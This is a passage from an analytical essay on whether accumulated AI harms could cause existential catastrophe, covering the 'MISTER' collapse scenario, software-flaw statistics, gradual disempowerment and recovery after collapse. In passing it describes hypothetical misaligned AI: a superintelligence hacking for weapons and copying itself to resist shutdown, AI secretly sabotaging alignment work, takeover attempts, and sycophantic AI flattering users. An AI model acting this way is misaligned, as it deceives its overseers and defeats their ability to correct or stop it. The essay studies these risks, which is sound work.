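Slow adoption would keep damage from building up quickly and give repair time to start. Repair has worked before. After the Flash Crash of 2010, regulators introduced curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply. Companies in the US garment, meatpacking and steamboat industries competed at the expense of safety until regulation made them bear the costs. Among developers of driverless cars, Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, while the more cautious Waymo did best.

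"AI as Normal Technology" also responds to Kasirzadeh. It argues that if AI is normal technology, systemic harms such as inequality and the erosion of trust matter far more than an AI takeover. It says this roughly matches moving attention from her decisive pathway to her accumulative one, but calls these harms "unlikely to be existential". It adds that her account relies heavily on attackers, whereas the paper is concerned with the current path of capitalism.

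That difference matters because slow adoption is a much weaker safeguard against attackers, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). An attacker doesn't have to retrain staff or wait for a regulator. Safety from misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much societies invest in resilience.

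Kapoor and Narayanan are optimistic about what investment in resilience can achieve. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders caught up through better browsers, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. But Kapoor and Narayanan call policy responses on resilience "underwhelming" and describe the US federal government as bad at the necessary legislating, funding and coordinating. Schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. In slides for a talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan is more positive about preparedness for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track."

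The admission about policy is important because the objection requires societies to repair the damage, and having enough time is only part of that.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, challenges an earlier step in the argument. Even if the effects of AI may well arrive gradually at first, that doesn't mean AI will keep behaving like past technologies. Accumulating harms call for the same caution, because they would look manageable for years even if they were going to end in collapse.

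### Many chances to stop

A related argument is that people would have many chances to prevent a catastrophe and would need to take only one. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this "checkpoints for intervention" argument from articles and interviews. Slightly simplified, it goes:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints.
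2. These include whether people build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and shut it down if it becomes a threat.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues think that most of these checkpoints would come too late. A superintelligence could obtain weapons by hacking instead of waiting for permission, and it could copy itself to many places. It might also become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption.

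They see more promise in the decision whether to build a dangerous system. But people would have to recognize the danger beforehand and then agree not to build the system. New models have shown abilities that their developers didn't predict, and no leading AI lab joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023.

The argument looks stronger when applied to slow harms, because ordinary AI systems don't outwit the people trying to switch them off, and several decades would contain far more than five opportunities to act. Its weaknesses still apply, though. Public trust can decline without anyone deciding that it should, so people may find it even harder to recognize when to intervene. Companies still have competitive reasons to carry on, and people who can intervene may still choose not to. A hospital also can't easily switch off a system that does half its work, even if the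 system isn't very intelligent.

Having many checkpoints also helps less if the same obstacle makes action less likely at all of them. Suppose a society has a 30% chance of acting at each of ten checkpoints. If those chances are independent, it misses all ten only about 3% of the time. Suppose instead that half of all societies have a 50% chance of acting each time, and the other half have only a 10% chance because a powerful industry resists. The average chance is still 30%, but the probability that a randomly chosen society misses all ten rises to about 17%.

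### Software flaws in 2026

Computer security has unusually good statistics because several organizations count the software flaws that companies and researchers publish. AI has made these counts rise steeply. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws for the year by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws.

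A newly published flaw may be old damage, since many of these flaws have been in widely used software for years. Finding them is the first step toward fixing them. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) describes an analysis by Talos, Cisco's security research group. Talos found that AI was working through decades of old code and had not discovered any new class of flaw. It expects the surge in published flaws to level off once AI has gone through the backlog and developers use it to check new code before release. Discoveries of format string flaws, a class of programming error that researchers identified in 2000, followed a similar course, climbing until 2005 and then declining.

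If Talos is right, much of the surge is repair. How many flaws attackers exploit is the greater concern. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was, for the time being, helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. By November, according to Cornelißen, VulnCheck's figure for the share of all flaws that attackers exploited was steady at about 1.4%.

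If the total number of flaws doubles and the exploited share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. An exploited share of 1.4% would mean about 670 exploited flaws in CVE.ICU's total for 2025 and 1,370 in its total for 2026 up to mid-November. Other counts have risen less. The table includes figures from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), as reported in Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026).

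| What the count covers | Who reports it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All published flaws | CVE.ICU | Up 103%, from all of 2025 to 14 November 2026 |
| Additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws | Talos | Up 37% in a year |
| Exploited flaws | Google | Up 71%, from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in January–August 2026 |
| Zero-days, which attackers exploit before a fix exists | Google | Up 38%, from 8 a month to 11 over the same periods |
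| High-risk flaws | Google | Up 167%, from 131 in January 2026 to 350 in August |

Attackers are therefore using more flaws than before, but the increase is smaller than the increase in discoveries. None of these counts measures the damage directly. For example, a flaw appears only once on the government's list, whether attackers use it against one organization or ten thousand. The list also lags behind events because officials wait for evidence of an attack before adding a flaw.

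The counts also don't show how quickly people install the fixes. Before June, Microsoft published about 100 flaws a month. In October it published 1,415, only one of which attackers had already exploited. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends that security teams decide what to fix first by considering known attacks, which of their systems are exposed and the effect on their business, not just severity scores. This is sensible, but it leaves some flaws open for longer.

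The people who fix software flaws are showing signs of strain. According to Hinton, Talos thinks large companies can handle the pressure for now, but open-source projects are receiving a flood of reports. Attackers can use AI to study a fix and work out what it repairs, so users who install it late may be in more danger than before. Researchers used to give companies about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Some now publish at once, reasoning that if one AI can find a flaw, any AI can. This is a small example of AI weakening a practice that people relied on to get flaws fixed.

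Microsoft's figures also count against the claim that AI's effects take decades, since its monthly total rose about fourteenfold in less than half a year. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an organization can find flaws without changing much. But it has to change more to install hundreds of fixes a month, so in this case slow adaptation delays fixing flaws more than finding them.

### Jobs and the share of income that goes to workers

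The evidence on work fits the objection better, at least up to the spring of 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the writer Derek Thompson, who found average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay mentions substantial losses in a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation, but these are far short of the 40% of jobs that disappear in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario.

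However, employment may be the wrong thing to watch. Kasirzadeh also worries about the concentration of wealth, and labor's share of national income can fall while nearly everyone keeps a job. Suppose national income rises from 100 to 110 while labor's share falls from 60% to 56%. Total pay still grows by almost 3%, from 60 to 61.6. The remaining income, which goes mainly to the owners of companies and property, grows by 21%, from 40 to 48.4.

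A fall in labor's share of income would matter to the accumulative pathway partly because it could weaken a means of repair, even if employment and wages looked healthy. Owners would have more money to spend on resisting taxes, and in Kasirzadeh's scenario corporate resistance to taxes is one reason a basic income falls short. The fall wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, since trade, market power and weaker unions can have the same effect.

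### Beliefs and elections

People also need roughly accurate beliefs to repair other kinds of damage, so harm to public information could be especially important. There is little evidence of such harm. In a December 2024 essay included in their list *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor looked at 78 election deepfakes and concluded that political misinformation is not an AI problem. AI has improved a great deal since then, and a collection of deepfakes can't show how many votes they changed.

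Experiments have found clearer effects on individuals. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Dawei Li, Bohan Jiang and Huan Liu cite a controlled study in which GPT-4 received personal information about the people it debated and was highly persuasive compared with human opponents. Newer models may well be more persuasive. They also cite a three-week study of sycophantic AI, which agrees with people too readily. Using it affected how people sought advice and their satisfaction with real-world social interactions.

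Other results are weaker or more favorable. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks and found no significant effects on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this doesn't show that the chatbot caused them, since unhappy people may use it more. In another study, AI companions made people less lonely, at least for a while.

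These experiments show that AI can influence people, but not that it has made a whole society less able to govern itself. They are also very short compared with the accumulative pathway. If AI reduced some measure of trust by 0.2% a week, trust would fall by 0.8% in four weeks, which a study could easily miss, and by about 65% in ten years if that rate continued. But people might also get used to AI and recover, as they have with some earlier forms of advertising, and a four-week study can't show which would happen.

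### Social media as a precedent

Social media is old enough to show how societies respond to harm that builds up. Li and colleagues argue that checking posts one at a time misses some of social media's effects. In one study, people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. The feedback changed what they wrote even if each post was acceptable on its own.

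They call the tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use "trajectory neglect". They think such harms are easy to overlook because no vivid event draws attention to them, the cause is uncertain and the effects are hard to measure. For example, if someone becomes isolated while using an AI assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, or the person may be using it because they are isolated. Averages can also hide differences between people. A study of adolescents found that social media use was associated with better well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest.

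Narayanan and Kapoor say the usual safeguards worked badly for social media. Market forces arguably didn't make companies put society's interests first, competition from TikTok pushed rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. They think the safeguards worked better in transport largely because its harms are easier to attribute. People know which company to blame when a driverless car hits someone, but researchers still disagree about how much social media contributes when public debate deteriorates. Transport has also had more than a century to develop its safety standards, and in the early decades of the car, people didn't think manufacturers were responsible for safety.

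Even a prompt response might not have helped. Li and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that showing people opposing opinions, an obvious remedy when they see too narrow a range, can increase political polarization.

Still, social media is better evidence that societies repair damage slowly than that the damage is an existential danger. Li and colleagues distinguish accumulative risk from existential risk and don't assume that the two are equally severe. Their examples mostly concern harm to individual users, such as growing reliance on an assistant or loss of privacy. Societies have also survived about two decades of social media with little regulation, perhaps because they were resilient or because the damage was never very large.

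### Harms that share the same repairers

Nearly all this evidence concerns one harm at a time, and for individual harms it supports the objection fairly well. The surge in software flaws comes largely from people finding old problems, employment had held up as of spring 2026, and nobody has shown that AI has seriously distorted a country's beliefs. Repair is often slow, but none of these measurements shows damage growing beyond control.

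The accumulative hypothesis is mainly about the combined effects of harms, which researchers have studied much less than individual harms. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that it is still uncertain how different feedback loops interact. The five groups of harms in her 2040 scenario form ten pairs, as well as larger combinations.

Studies that each examine one harm could all be reassuring and still miss the danger from the harms combined. In the earlier example, society can repair at most 10 units of damage a year. If cyberattacks, job losses and misinformation each add 4 units a year, any one of them alone would settle at a damage level of about 22.5, far from the threshold. Together they add 12, which is more than society can repair, so the damage keeps growing. This can happen even if no harm makes another worse, as long as repairing them depends on the same legislators, courts, public money and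 attention.

Efforts to repair one harm can also help with others. A government that learns to regulate one kind of AI may regulate the next one faster, and a frightening but limited disaster might persuade people to fund more repair. The figure of 10 would then rise, possibly enough for repair to keep up with the damage. Researchers could start to find out by tracking several harms in the same places, for example by checking whether towns that lose jobs to automation also become slower to fix security flaws in their schools and hospitals.

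## Whether a slow catastrophe needs a final trigger

Once AI harms together exceed society's capacity to repair them, the damage keeps growing even without a further shock. But Kasirzadeh's definition of the accumulative hypothesis also includes a "triggering event" that causes the final collapse. Her MISTER scenario ends with such an event, a coordinated cyberattack on three continents. This is puzzling, because she introduced the accumulative pathway as an alternative to catastrophe through one huge event.

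Kasirzadeh also describes the trigger's necessary size and its origin in different ways. She writes in her introduction that a "modest perturbation" can bring down a fragile system, but the attack in MISTER leaves billions of people without electricity. She attributes the final stress to "external events" in one passage, but also calls the attack a culmination of escalating cybersecurity threats, which would make it part of the accumulation.

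### A large attack on a weak society

A critic could say that MISTER describes a decisive catastrophe in a weakened world. Existing conditions affect how much harm any catastrophe does, but nobody would call an asteroid impact accumulative because people had stored too little food to survive it. On this view, the attack destroys civilization, and the earlier harms are only risk factors that make civilization easier to destroy.

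Whether the critic is right depends on what would have happened without the attack. If a discarded cigarette starts a fire in a forest that has been dry for months, where campers, power lines and lightning produce sparks every day, the forest would probably have burned within the week anyway. The drought then explains the fire better than the cigarette does, although people usually say the cigarette caused it and treat the drought as a background condition. If someone soaks a wet forest in gasoline and lights it, the arsonist explains the fire and the weather hardly matters.

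The resilience model gives a rough measure of this. Suppose one shock arrives each year and conditions otherwise stay the same. When the model society is at full strength, about one shock in 150 is large enough to cause collapse, so preventing that shock delays collapse by about 150 years on average. Near the threshold, 59% of shocks are large enough, so preventing one of them delays collapse by only 1.7 years. That delay would still be valuable if people used it to make repairs. Otherwise, they would have to prevent nearly every shock from then on.

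Suppose a heat wave in 2040 overloads a regional power grid for two days. Twenty years earlier, the region would have recovered within a week. But by 2040 its spare parts come from a rival economic bloc, residents don't believe official messages about which water is safe, and hospital staff no longer know how to work without their AI systems, so the blackout spreads and society collapses. A storm or a faulty software update could have caused the same collapse a year later, so the region's weaknesses explain it better than the heat wave does.

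Now suppose that an attack destroys most of the large power-grid transformers on every continent, and that replacing them takes many years. Even a society with honest media, full employment and well-trained hospital staff would probably collapse. AI may have done a lot of damage beforehand, but the result would have been much the same without that damage. This catastrophe should therefore be classed as decisive rather than accumulative, even though it happens late.

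MISTER falls between these cases. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents have no precedent, so without this attack the world of 2040 might have gone a long time without a shock that large. In that case, the attack explains much of the collapse. If a far smaller shock would have been enough, Kasirzadeh would have made a stronger case by using one.

Judging the size of a trigger also means considering how hard it is to produce. Suppose AI systems could break into a company's network cheaply and without human help. That ability would still fall far short of blacking out three continents. But if one intrusion didn't happen, another could more easily take its place, which favors explaining a collapse by the prior weakness. Attacks large enough to need no prior weakness might also become easier, which would favor the critic.

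Accumulating harms can also produce their own triggers. In MISTER, for example, insecure household devices become botnets. At the point in the resilience model where 11% of shocks cause collapse, one shock a year leads to collapse in about nine years on average. If the harms that weakened society also raise the rate to four shocks a year, the average falls to a little over two years. The critic's division between an outside attack and a weakened world works badly here, because the same harms produce both.

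### Collapse without a shock

In the resilience model, a society can also collapse without a shock, because worsening conditions eventually remove the state in which institutions work well. Something similar happens in the earlier example, where three kinds of harm together outgrow repair. Neither case fits Kasirzadeh's definition, because neither has a triggering event. But both fit well with a threshold she describes in a footnote, beyond which counterbalancing feedback "can no longer contain an escalating process".

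Real societies would seldom collapse in this pure form, because small shocks keep occurring. At the start of the model, it takes a drop of 1.00 in how well institutions function to cause collapse. By the time the supporting conditions r have fallen to −0.384, just before the good state disappears, a drop of about 0.05 is enough. Under the earlier assumption about the size of shocks, about four in five shocks would be that large. Some minor event would almost certainly come just before the collapse, and historians would probably name the collapse after it.

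So requiring a trigger does little to weaken the accumulative hypothesis, as long as the trigger can be small. The requirement is a serious problem only if the trigger has to be rare and enormous, as it appears to be in MISTER. Kasirzadeh could have avoided the critic's objection by saying that resilience declines until ordinary shocks are enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Loss of control without a collapse

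Gradual disempowerment needs neither a trigger nor a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument with why economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well. Jan Kulveit's *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025) says this is mostly because these systems have needed people. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Ideas spread only through human minds, so a culture that killed off its followers would not last long. If AI can do all this work more cheaply, these systems lose much of their reason to serve people well.

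Elections and consumer choice also keep institutions responsive and would remain, but their force depends partly on people's ability to withhold labor or cooperation. A government may find it easier to ignore a strike if machines do the work, or protesters if its police are robots that never refuse an order.

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the conference version of a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that incremental improvements in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power. AI would only have to become a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship.

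*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes how the process might unfold. In its scenario, a financial firm's AI outperforms human traders, and politicians win elections with help from AI advisers. These early users gain influence, so their competitors copy them. Later, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price falls sharply, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. The AI systems follow directions throughout, but they pursue measures of success that don't quite match what is good for people.

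Humanity could lose control of the world without anyone deciding to hand it over. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats humanity's control over its future as a collective capacity to set goals and change them. No central authority exercises this capacity, and many local decisions to delegate can erode it until it disappears, even if each decision is sensible. Delegation can also weaken people's ability to reclaim the decisions they have delegated. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which institutions that bypass human judgment get worse at exercising it. Eventually people still have their votes and formal authority but lack the expertise and standing to contest AI systems' decisions.

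Changes in the economy, the state and culture can then reinforce one another:

- As AI companies earn a larger share of national income, governments depend on them for taxes and listen to them more.
- Governments that depend on these companies are less likely to pass laws that would keep people in important jobs.
- Companies with more money can produce more AI-generated news and entertainment, some of which makes handing decisions to AI seem normal or admirable.
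- A public that admires AI decision-making elects politicians who want more of it.

Such loops resemble those in Kasirzadeh's account. But simple systems with no general abilities could contribute to MISTER, while gradual disempowerment requires AI that can replace people almost everywhere. The technology it assumes is therefore closer to that of the decisive pathway, though the process is slower.

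*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows for people to remain numerous and prosperous even after permanent disempowerment. It defines permanent disempowerment as people having lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction and permanently lacking any realistic way to regain it. Delegation alone meets neither condition, since people often delegate while keeping the power to change the rules. The analysis also scores human influence from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). A low score describes influence at one time, so it doesn't show that the loss is permanent. The score also doesn't show how influence is divided among people, which is the subject of the main criticism of gradual disempowerment.

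### Who would lose power

The AI researcher Tom Davidson argues in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that the process would take power from most people but not everyone. People who stop earning wages can still own companies and machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do, competition might push those wages close to the cost of running the systems, because computing power can expand quickly, and governments could tax whatever was left. Wealthy people would also still choose which culture to buy, even if AI produced all of it.

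Davidson makes a similar point about the state. A few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the governments that matter most to AI. If AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what its users want, these people could ask it where their decisions were leading. They would have strong reasons to avoid losing power, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He grants that everyone could lose power even with aligned AI, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

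The argument from ownership is weaker than it looks, because owners depend on a state that enforces their rights. Someone with a job can recover from losing their savings, but someone who lives entirely on investments may not. Formal authority can also outlast real power. British tax officials still collect money in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how the government spends it. The analogy is limited because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, rather than by gradually delegating it for convenience.

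Kulveit thinks critics often play a "shell game", always assuming that some other part of society will solve the problem. They say that if automation removes people's economic power, the state will redistribute income. If the state neglects citizens, democratic culture will restrain it. If culture drifts, economics or government will correct it. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but all three systems would depend less on people at the same time. This argument is a good reply to anyone who examines a single system, but it is less effective against Davidson, who examines all three and still asks how the most powerful people in the world would lose out.

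Davidson also sees less urgency than in a sudden takeover, because people would understand the problem much better once it had begun and could use powerful AI to help solve it. However, in a forum discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors argues that even if everyone had a completely loyal AI representative, the representatives might not solve important collective action problems. A company's AI might explain that every company would benefit from slowing down, but that this company would go bankrupt if it slowed down alone. Davidson expects the leading companies and states to face one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. That seems plausible for a handful of participants but much less so for hundreds.

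Kulveit adds that the companies and governments building loyal AI would already rely on weaker AI, so society would differ from today's. The loyal AI might serve those institutions rather than any person.

Gradual disempowerment without a takeover also seems to require AI that is only partly aligned. Badly misaligned AI may seize power, which would be a takeover, and very well aligned AI should help people keep control. Davidson suspects that the range in between is unstable. Millions of AI systems thinking over a hundred times faster than people would spend years working on alignment. They would probably either solve the problem or secretly sabotage the work, and sabotage would again mean a takeover.

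But he finds the argument more convincing when he tries to improve it. In his version, about 20 companies in several rival blocs sell advanced AI. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. Some people still want the truth, but they use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Everyone else finds reasons to approve of what they are already doing.

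Other critics question how far the loss of power would go or whether it would be bad. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI, and regards the case for expecting AI to become that powerful as speculative. Bales is discussing takeover, but the point also applies to slow losses of power, since people could more easily reclaim control from weaker systems. Both Davidson and 80,000 Hours note that handing decisions to benevolent AI could turn out well. Humanity might then lose control but keep its potential, so the outcome wouldn't be an existential catastrophe.

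Jedlička's complaint that resistance is missing applies especially to Kulveit and colleagues, who describe disempowerment as following from "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives". People who lose their jobs and political influence are unlikely to accept the loss as natural. Resistance would be most effective early, while companies and armies still needed people, so the argument depends on whether enough people recognized the danger in time.

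Davidson's criticism casts serious doubt on the claim that every human would lose power, but it gives much less reason to think that a slow catastrophe needs a trigger. He accepts that competition could concentrate power in a few hands without anyone trying to seize it. If a small group then ruled permanently and wasted most of humanity's potential, that would be an existential catastrophe even without a coup or a collapse.

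### When the outcome is settled

A catastrophe can have a decisive moment without a visible trigger. Kasirzadeh supports her account of the conventional view by quoting Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be a "single decisive event rather than any combination of events that is bad in sum". She treats this as a description of sudden disasters, but Ord is contrasting one event with many and doesn't mention speed in that sentence. He goes on to call an existential catastrophe "the point where we failed", which fits his dating of a climate catastrophe by its point of no return. He seems to use "decisive" to mean that the event settles the outcome, whether or not it is abrupt.

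A slow process can have a point after which catastrophe can no longer be prevented. Suppose that the last engineers who can run a country's power grid without AI retire in 2045, and nobody trains replacements. The grid keeps running for another twenty years. When the AI systems fail, nobody can restart it, and investigators conclude that 2045 was the last year in which the country could have prevented the disaster, though the public may have barely noticed the retirements at the time.

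Whether one event settles the outcome is therefore separate from whether the damage appears suddenly:

| | Damage appears suddenly | Damage appears slowly |
|---|---|---|
| One step settles the outcome | An attacker releases a pathogen that kills almost everyone | A government gives AI irreversible control of its army, and people lose their rights over the next century |
| Many steps settle the outcome | An ordinary blackout brings down a world that decades of AI harms have weakened | Gradual disempowerment |

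Kasirzadeh's definitions cover only sudden outcomes. Her decisive and accumulative hypotheses differ in their causes, since a pathogen and a blackout could both end civilization within a year. Calling one pathway "abrupt" and the other "gradual" obscures this.

Probabilities can make the difference between decisive and accumulative pathways more precise. Greaves suggests defining an existential catastrophe by how much expected value an event destroys, and thinks a definition based on lost potential, properly understood, is equivalent. Suppose a good long-term future starts out 90% likely. In the weakened world, thirty years of AI harms reduce the chance to 20%, and then a blackout reduces it to zero. The earlier harms account for 70 of the 90 percentage points lost, and the blackout accounts for 20. If an attack on a healthy world instead reduces the chance from 90% to zero at once, the attack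 accounts for the whole loss. A pathway could then count as decisive if most of the loss happens in one step, regardless of the visible event's size.

Greaves also favors a method called imaging, which roughly means asking what an event would change if it happened, not what it would reveal. This is useful for judging triggers. A month-long blackout might make people much more pessimistic, partly because it showed them how fragile their society had already become. With imaging, we leave out that discovery and count only the harm the blackout does.

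Some losses still have no decisive step. If ninety small delegations of power to AI each reduced the chance of a good future by one percentage point, none of them would be the point where humanity failed. One could choose a cutoff, such as the moment when the chance falls below 5%, but 4% or 6% would be just as reasonable. Ord's wording appears to exclude this case because the harm comes from many events combined. Yet humanity would have lost as much as if a sudden disaster had caused the same drop. This seems to be a problem with requiring a single event rather than a reason to think such a loss is impossible.

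### How one pathway affects the other

The two pathways can also combine. In *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025) describe threats that grow by weakening whatever would stop them. For example, a criminal organization might take control of a city by intimidating witnesses, corrupting the police and building a reputation that silences opponents, with each success weakening the next response. An AI seeking power could weaken society's defenses in the same way, but it might not have to if ordinary AI harms had already weakened them.

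Kulveit accepts that gradual disempowerment is most relevant if no rapid loss of control happens first, but says it also raises the risk of coups. An AI that already runs ministries and armies has less left to seize, and fewer people can refuse its orders.

Suppose that AI systems make five independent attempts to take over, each with a 2% chance of success against a healthy society. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. If years of accumulated harm raise the chance per attempt to 10%, the total becomes 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Preventing all the attempts would eliminate this risk, while repairing society would reduce it by about 31 percentage points. Those 31 points depend on both the accumulated harm and the takeover attempts, so adding separate estimates for the two pathways will count some of the danger twice.

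A sudden event can also contribute to a slow catastrophe. A failed AI takeover might damage power grids and leave governments suspicious of one another. Fear of another attempt might lead states to adopt mass surveillance or rush badly designed AI defenses into use. Society could survive the attempt but be so weakened that a smaller shock destroys it ten years later.

But damage to society wouldn't always help a powerful AI. A MISTER-like collapse would interrupt the electricity and maintenance that today's systems depend on. If people had stopped using AI because they no longer trusted it, a hostile system would also have less to control. Accumulated harm would help a takeover most if it weakened courts, elections and public trust while leaving the data centers running.

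## When accumulated damage becomes irrecoverable

Accumulated AI harms might end in a sudden collapse or a slow loss of human control, but either outcome is existential only if humanity never recovers. Kasirzadeh first answers the objection that history gives little reason to expect permanent damage, since civilizations have collapsed many times and humanity has survived and rebuilt.

### Past collapses and a connected world

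The fall of the Western Roman Empire was about as severe as any past collapse. The city of Rome, the first to pass a million inhabitants, didn't regain its peak population until the 1930s. But most of the world carried on, and Grist quotes Luke Kemp, who wrote the history of collapse *Goliath's Curse*, saying that to a peasant in Spain the fall "may have barely been perceptible". People who grew food without much help from the empire could keep growing it afterward.

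Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected than any past civilization, so a collapse in one place could spread everywhere. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

This is a good reason to think that a modern collapse could be worldwide, but not that it would be permanent. COVID-19 reached almost every country, but trade and travel recovered. Even a worldwide collapse may be hard to cause. Luisa Rodriguez asked experts about a catastrophe that kills half the world's population but leaves infrastructure intact, and most thought it exceedingly unlikely that food, water and power systems would fail everywhere (*What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, forum post, 2020).

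Interconnection does indirectly make a collapse more likely to be permanent, because a worldwide collapse would leave nobody outside to help. Kasirzadeh doesn't mention this. In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Florian Jehn (2024) estimates that a pre-industrial society typically needs about 500 years to become a rich industrial one. China made much of this change in 50 years, cutting the share of its workers in agriculture from about 80% to 25%, because it could use technology other countries already had. Survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no industrial neighbor to copy or buy machines from, so they would probably recover more slowly.

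### Survivors, knowledge and time

Rodriguez counts civilization as collapsed when nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, electricity and effective government, have been down for more than six months. She then considers how many people would have to die before extinction became likely.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction within about a generation |
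|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% to 99.9999% | 80,000 to 8,000 | None assumed | Passes 50% somewhere in this range |

She expects leftover food and supplies to keep some survivors alive for one to ten years, long enough to learn to farm, fish or hunt. Many would already know how, since probably 1 to 2 billion people today are subsistence farmers. As few as 100 to 1,000 people might be enough to repopulate the Earth.

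Survivors would also be scattered, so a single drought or epidemic would be unlikely to kill them all. Suppose that 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about one in 3,000. Rodriguez acknowledges that the result depends on this assumption. If there were also a 5% chance of a change in the climate that no group could survive, the risk of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were.

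Rebuilding would take much longer than learning to survive. Jehn estimates that it would take about 5,000 years if conditions are favorable, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. The estimate includes about 2,000 years to get from hunting and gathering to established farming, 2,500 to reach a complex pre-industrial society, and 500 to industrialize.

Most survivors wouldn't have to start from the beginning. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill considers a catastrophe that kills 99% of people. The 80 million survivors would be about as many people as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would have today's tools, buildings and written knowledge. In a rough draft on technological stagnation from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez guesses that such advantages would let survivors industrialize 3 to 90 times faster than humanity did the first time. She estimates that this would take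 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic case.

She turns these times into odds by asking whether a natural disaster would kill the survivors first. Based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, she puts that risk at one in 870,000 a year. The chance of surviving for 33,000 years is then

(1 − 1/870,000)³³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 96%,

and the chance of surviving for 100 years is 99.99%. Her own range for the odds of recovery is 97% to 99.99%. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery and existential risk in *How Worlds Collapse*, also considers both extinction and unrecoverable collapse unlikely, though he doesn't rule them out.

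### Obstacles to rebuilding

Rodriguez's 97% is the chance that no natural disaster kills the survivors before they have had time to rebuild. It assumes that they would succeed given enough time, which leaves out the important possibility that they stagnate. When she posted the draft, she warned that parts of it were probably wrong, and she thought stagnation somewhat more likely than she had when writing it.

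Climate change was probably her biggest reason. People in several regions developed farming independently, but only after the climate became stable about 11,700 years ago. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for those people, and temperatures might not return to current levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

Survivors would also have fewer natural resources. Industrialized countries have already mined much of the coal that was easiest to reach, and MacAskill worries that 80 million survivors would struggle to industrialize without it. Metals may be less of a problem because survivors could melt down metal from the ruins. Jehn thinks people would probably regain a pre-industrial way of life within a few thousand years if the collapse left the planet in reasonable condition, but is quite uncertain whether they would get further.

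Recovery is also hard to predict because the Industrial Revolution happened only once, so nobody knows how much luck it required. On Rodriguez's pessimistic assumptions, a farming society would wait 90,000 years on average for another one. At the natural extinction rate she uses, survivors would still have about a 91% chance of industrializing before they died out. But if a small population and a damaged climate raised the risk of extinction to one in 20,000 a year, the chance would be only about 18%. The chance of recovery therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the world would be for survivors.

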